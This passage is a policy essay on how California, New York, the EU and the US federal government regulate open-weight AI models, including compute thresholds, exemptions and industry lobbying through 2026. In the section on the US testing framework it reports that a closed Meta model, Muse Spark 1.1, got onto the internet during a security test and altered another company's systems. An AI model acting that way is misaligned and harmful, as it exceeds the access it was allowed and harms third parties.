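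SB 53 also spares most people who adapt open models. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations of its own, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it modestly doesn't inherit the original developer's duties. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but not weights they have already published.

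In New York, Hochul's signing memo addressed another problem for open developers, who may have to report incidents involving copies of their models that others have modified. The report may then describe the limits of what the company knows, according to the memo as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law also exempts universities doing academic research. But large developers must register with a new state office, renew their filing every two years and help pay for the programme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the office can impose further reporting duties. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

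Critics think the two states gave up too much. New York senator Andrew Gounardes had wanted companies to report any theft of a model's weights at once, before anyone could misuse them. The amended text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury (San Francisco Public Press, 2026). This concession benefits closed developers, since open developers' weights are already free to download. Open developers gained more from the removal of New York's release ban.

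### How much of this can the coalitions take credit for?

Supporters of open models changed SB 1047. Calvin says that legislators added the $10 million floor to protect the open-source ecosystem, and the Assembly committee rewrote the shutdown duty after constant complaints from the same community. It is harder to credit the letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The committee had dealt with shutdowns almost two months before the letter, and the three organisations had not asked for a $10 million floor. The change to "reasonable care" best matches their request, but the California Chamber of Commerce had also attacked "reasonable assurance", as the committee recorded in June. Mozilla had been in contact with Wiener's staff, so it may have influenced the bill in ways the letter does not show.

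Many of the bill's critics could have influenced the veto. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and so did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which told Wiener it would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership in technology. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, reported that eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Newsom for a veto and that Nancy Pelosi had warned of unintended consequences. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with how it worked. Newsom had plenty of reasons to listen to senior members of his own party, and his veto message contains no argument that only Mozilla or the Alliance had made.

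In New York, the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline, at least four times as much as the Alliance. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, attacked one of the bill's authors, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. New York venture capitalists warned of harm to open-source developers in a letter carried by Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, and several trade associations asked for rules on misuse rather than on models in a letter posted by the R Street Institute (2025).

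Hochul's changes also only partly match the Alliance's requests. She removed the release ban, which the Alliance would have welcomed, but kept the compute threshold and the published safety plans, both of which it had criticised. The letters legislators received would predict the result even less well, since 73 of the 79 supported the original bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The lawmakers' files may contain better evidence. The newspaper asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry about SB 53, but he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release it. California law exempts such correspondence from disclosure. In New York, the governor and legislators negotiated the amendments to the RAISE Act in private.

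## What did the EU and the US federal government decide about open models?

The European Union agreed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models in December 2023, almost two years before California passed SB 53. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models are in the most capable class. The US federal government never went as far. It required reports from the largest developers in 2023, but in 2025 it dropped that requirement and began to promote open models. In August 2026 it reportedly left American open models out of a voluntary testing programme.

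### What Mistral and the French government wanted

By mid-November 2023, Spain, which was chairing the talks between EU governments, had proposed a compromise. All foundation models would have to meet basic transparency and documentation requirements, and some stricter requirements would apply only to models used on a large scale. Open Future, which campaigns for open source, welcomed the plan in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* as close to its own July proposal, and argued that such rules would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage.

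France, Germany and Italy opposed the plan and wanted "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow a code of conduct. According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, the three governments thought the AI Act should regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, but not the underlying models. Developers would publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended one meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

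Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' position to pressure from national AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that strict rules would leave them far behind American and Chinese competitors. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also objected on principle. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C, even though people can use it to write malware.

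Mensch added that language models are like C at a higher level of abstraction, but this weakens his comparison, because the higher the level of abstraction, the less the user needs to know. Someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how to program, but with a capable enough model they would only have to ask for it.

Three Mistral employees and the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had signed the Mozilla statement about two weeks earlier. Mozilla itself had urged the EU to keep generative AI within the Act. Other open developers also accepted some rules for models. EleutherAI published a set of proposals calling for "proportional requirements" for foundation models, adapted to open-source development. Supporters of open models therefore disagreed in Brussels about rules for models, a question the Mozilla statement had left out.

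The final deal made the rules binding, so the three governments did not get their main demand. But the negotiators reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models and gave open models a partial exemption. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying in Brussels, concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies had "successfully captured the policy-making process". That seems too strong, because their campaign failed to keep models out of the law, although it may well have made the rules lighter.

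Mistral's interests also went beyond openness. In February 2024 it launched its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, so an exemption for open models would not have covered it. A year later, Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, Bertuzzi (2025) reported, but he called regulation "in a workable state" and said Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market.

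### Which open models does the AI Act exempt?

The Act's term for foundation models is "general-purpose AI models". As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Llama 2 70B, trained with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify.

The table shows how the duties differ for open-source models. A closed model without systemic risk has all of the first five.

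| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
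| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer may not make money from it. The Act does not define "open-source", as the law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024), so the Commission had some room to interpret the term. According to Slaughter and May, another law firm, the Commission's guidelines reject licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require a further agreement above a set number of users. Meta's Llama 2 licence would not qualify, because it sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

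This test is stricter than the everyday meaning of "open", but unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, it does not require developers to publish their training code or a full description of their data.

### Why the exemption lapses for the most capable models

The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open release already provides transparency. A company that can download a model and read about its architecture depends less on documentation from the developer. But publishing a model doesn't replace testing beforehand whether it could help someone carry out a biological attack, because attackers can get the weights as soon as outside testers can.

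The Act therefore withdraws the exemption from models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above this threshold.

Developers can challenge the presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, and can argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than expected from its training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These two provisions partly address the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, but they give officials a lot of discretion.

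A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is equivalent to training the model on about 5 trillion more tokens, far more than most start-ups use for fine-tuning. Even above the limit, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The original developer must assess systemic risks that may arise from the model's development or use. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required the original developer to consider what others might do with its model.

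### What the EU enforces in December 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, examine a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, including the Llama 3.1 family, have until August 2027 to comply.

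The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Developers of large open models, which the EU has not banned, could only partly comply, because copies would remain on other people's machines.

Many of the Act's rules on uses take effect later than its rules on models. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants. The EU is therefore enforcing the kind of rules on models that Mistral and the French government opposed before many of the rules on uses, the kind they preferred, take effect.

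Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This rule directly affects open image models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists a separate exemption for free and open-source systems, as distinct from models, but that exemption does not cover prohibited practices, so someone who gives away a tool for making such images cannot rely on it.

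### Biden's order and the study of open weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was less strict than the EU's law. A company that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The company did not need permission to train the model or to publish it.

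The order left open whether the government should ever restrict published weights, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter with nearly 50 signatories. According to Mozilla's summary, the letter cited the research by Kapoor and colleagues in asking the department to judge open models by their marginal risk. It also asked the government to promote openness and not to leave the policy to national security agencies alone.

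The letter's signatories wanted policy to "focus more on AI applications, not models". Four months earlier, Mark Surman had told senators to be sceptical of regulating only the application layer. The two positions are compatible, because Surman was discussing who should pay when a chatbot gives harmful advice, while the letter was about whether to restrict publication. But an official who read only the letter could easily have thought Mozilla was allied with IBM.

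Mozilla was blunter in its own commentary. It said companies citing the danger of misuse as a reason for secrecy had "a clear agenda to stifle competition" and limit oversight. In separate comments to the department, Mozilla warned that badly designed policy could put American leadership in technology at risk, an argument about national interest that was absent from the 2023 statement.

Judging by its later statement, the AI Alliance stressed the benefits of open models for science and society in its comments. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" at that time. It recommended that officials instead collect evidence about particular risks, evaluate it and be ready to act. The NTIA also found too little evidence to say that restrictions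 would never be justified.

The Alliance had reason to say it was "particularly encouraged" by this conclusion, because the NTIA left the burden of proof with those who wanted restrictions. The approach suits harms that grow gradually, such as fraud, since officials can notice an increase and respond before the next model comes out. It is much less suited to the first open model with a new and very dangerous ability, because the evidence might be an attack, and by then the weights would already be public.

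Nobody can tell how much the coalitions' comments influenced the NTIA's advice. The advice resembled what both had asked for, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also just published a favourable statement about open weights. The Alliance quoted that statement.

### From repeal to promotion, 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration published an export rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights the developer had published. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model covered by the rule to a single customer in some countries, but not to publish the weights of its own model for everyone.

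Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, and in May 2025 his administration dropped the export rule before companies had to comply. The NTIA's plan had depended on officials learning what the most capable models could do. Revoking the order ended the reporting requirement that would have given them some of that information, though a government institute continued to test models, including Kimi K3 in 2026.

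Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by saying the government should encourage open models, though it left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that this gave them "geostrategic value". It also proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

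In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel replied that governments promoting open models had left the risks "largely unaddressed". They wanted better technical safeguards, new standards and more work on preparing society for misuse, but did not ask governments to stop promoting open models. The Action Plan provided for testing models for national security risks, but it set no limit above which a developer should withhold the weights.

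### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

A year later the same administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked it third among all models and another second. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

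Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as doubting that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI had more reason than most to complain about copying.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Six of the 25 had been founding partners of the AI Alliance: Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow. Mozilla and Mistral signed too. PPC Land (2026) reported 77 signatories within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. A later copy of the letter lists about 270. The AI Alliance itself is not on that list, but three more of its founding partners, AMD, Intel and Red Hat, are.

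The signatories first argue on economic grounds that a business can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Competition between developers, they say, also creates competition between the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. A customer that has the weights can also keep its data and improvements when it changes supplier.

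On security, they argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. This is true, but a defender could also get one from a closed developer that trusts it. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during the July breach shows why a defender might not want to depend on that trust.

They ask the government to pay for computing, datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for its unlawful use. Willison found the defense of distillation the one surprising part of the letter, but many of the signatories build on other companies' models, and Kratsios had made his accusation only a day or so earlier.

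### What had changed since the 2023 statement?

In 2023 the Mozilla signatories wanted openness to be "a global priority", but the letter Mozilla signed in 2026 mentions American leadership in its title and American sovereignty twice in its text. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the letter does not name China or Moonshot. Most readers in Washington would still have connected the letter with them.

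The new argument does not fit the campaign very well. The restrictions officials were considering would have applied to Chinese models, so if the letter succeeded, its immediate effect would be to keep those models available to American companies. The signatories could reasonably reply that American developers learn from Chinese open models and that a rule against foreign weights might soon spread to domestic ones, but neither point appears in the letter.

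The signatories also concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, which the 2023 statement had left out. They still conclude that prohibiting open weights would be the wrong response, but their position leaves room for testing a model before release or holding back an unusually dangerous one.

The 2026 letter also had a more specific target than the statement, because officials had publicly threatened Chinese developers and some reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese weights.

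The supporters had also changed. Individuals signed the 2023 statement, including many academics and the heads of several civil-liberties groups. Organisations signed the 2026 letter, most of them companies, and the August list includes no university or civil-liberties group. The companies can claim with some authority that open models are useful to business, but they are less qualified to vouch for the models' safety.

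### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) names IBM, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the founding partners. The list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* has since grown to more than 100 organisations, including Mozilla, Mistral and EleutherAI but not Meta, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

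Members share tools for protecting software and AI agents. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a file format for weights that does not let an attacker hide a program in the file. IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches for open-source software, and Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents look for bugs, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could use them. These tools protect people who run AI from outside attack, but they do little about someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

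The new alliance asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A model can be both, and Nvidia's announcement partly concedes this by calling the risks of misuse real. It adds that these risks are "not unique to open systems", but this reply has the same weakness as the Mozilla statement's point about proprietary technology.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

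Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it keeps secret. He also fears that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case, since the developer can't monitor or withdraw them. But he sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

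He proposed three measures instead: stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the letter about cost, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and he used biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to find, but making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. In software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes install a fix the day it comes out. The letter's evidence comes almost entirely from software, so we can learn little from it about biology.

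The proposal for mandatory tests does not specify what happens when an open model fails. If the developer may not publish it, the test works as a licence for the most capable models, and Amodei's opposition to a ban on open weights "as a category" is consistent with banning individual models. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test achieves little. A failed open model would also be harder to fix, because the fix has to keep working after other people modify the model. Amodei mentions research on building models in parts as one possible solution.

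Anthropic sells access to closed models, and chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors whatever Amodei's reasons for wanting them. But OpenAI and Google have much the same business and they signed, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain who refused. Uren relays a report that every few months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models, but the report comes from a single anonymous source and doesn't identify any company.

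### The exemption of August 2026

Trump signed a new executive order on AI security on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement or mention open weights.

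Officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. It exempted open models made by American companies, according to the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same, citing three people familiar with the policy.

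The White House has not published the framework, so the exemption is known only from anonymous sources, and its limits are uncertain. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, says open models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

The exemption is defensible because the leading open models trail closed ones by some months on cyber tasks. A government that tests each closed model at release will usually know what a given level of ability means before an open model reaches it, so testing the open model as well would add less information.

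The opposing argument is that an open release cannot be undone, so the month before it is the last chance for a test to prevent harm. By this reasoning, open models would be tested first once their hacking abilities became dangerous, even if closed models had reached that level earlier.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes a related argument using an example from Meta. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was about to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy argues that publishing them was no reason to skip a review. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might not be advanced enough to need a review even if they were closed, which weakens the example. But MacCarthy is right that publishing a model's weights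 does not make it behave better.

MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban on an open model that failed its tests. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on rented computers, and American law can reach both the companies that host the weights and those that rent out the computers. A ban would probably stop most businesses from using the model. It would do less to stop a determined attacker who already had a copy, particularly as large models such as Muse Spark Open become easier to run at home.

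### Did the companies win the exemption?

MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The letter came out 11 days before officials presented the framework, which is consistent with that explanation. But the 60-day deadline for the framework was 1 August, so officials had already had more than seven weeks to work on it when the letter appeared. They may have decided on the exemption by then.

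The letter's signatories opposed restrictions on open models but did not mention the framework or testing before release. MacCarthy himself says the campaign was aimed at the threat to restrict Chinese models. The letter may have made officials more cautious about anything that could look like an attack on open models, but that is a weaker link than if the government had granted the signatories' request.

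There are also explanations that don't involve a letter. Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, already publicly championed open weights. A year earlier, the Action Plan had committed the administration to encouraging open models. Open models were also still behind, so there was little immediate need to include them in a framework for models with the strongest hacking abilities.

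Competition with China probably mattered most. Fear of Chinese progress led officials to threaten Moonshot, but it also gave them a reason not to burden American open developers, because most of the capable open models were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) noted in September in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would send governments, universities and start-ups around the world to Chinese models without slowing China down. A government that believed this would probably exempt American open models even if neither Mozilla nor IBM had ever organised anything.

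The argument about China is a good reason to want American open models, but it has little bearing on how safe they are. It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish theirs. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open weights. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, an American developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model could no longer say that users would get the same thing from China.

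### Where federal policy stood in December 2026

As of early December, no federal rule stopped an American company from publishing a model's weights or required it to submit the model for testing first. This position rests on executive policy, which a president can change quickly. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

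The government had also shown that it could act against a particular model without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. Such an order works because the developer still controls the model. It is unclear whether the department could use the same power to stop an open release in advance, and after a release the developer could not switch off copies that others had downloaded.

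Advocates of open models want firmer legal protection than an unpublished exemption. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories had become the world's default source of them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying they lower the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
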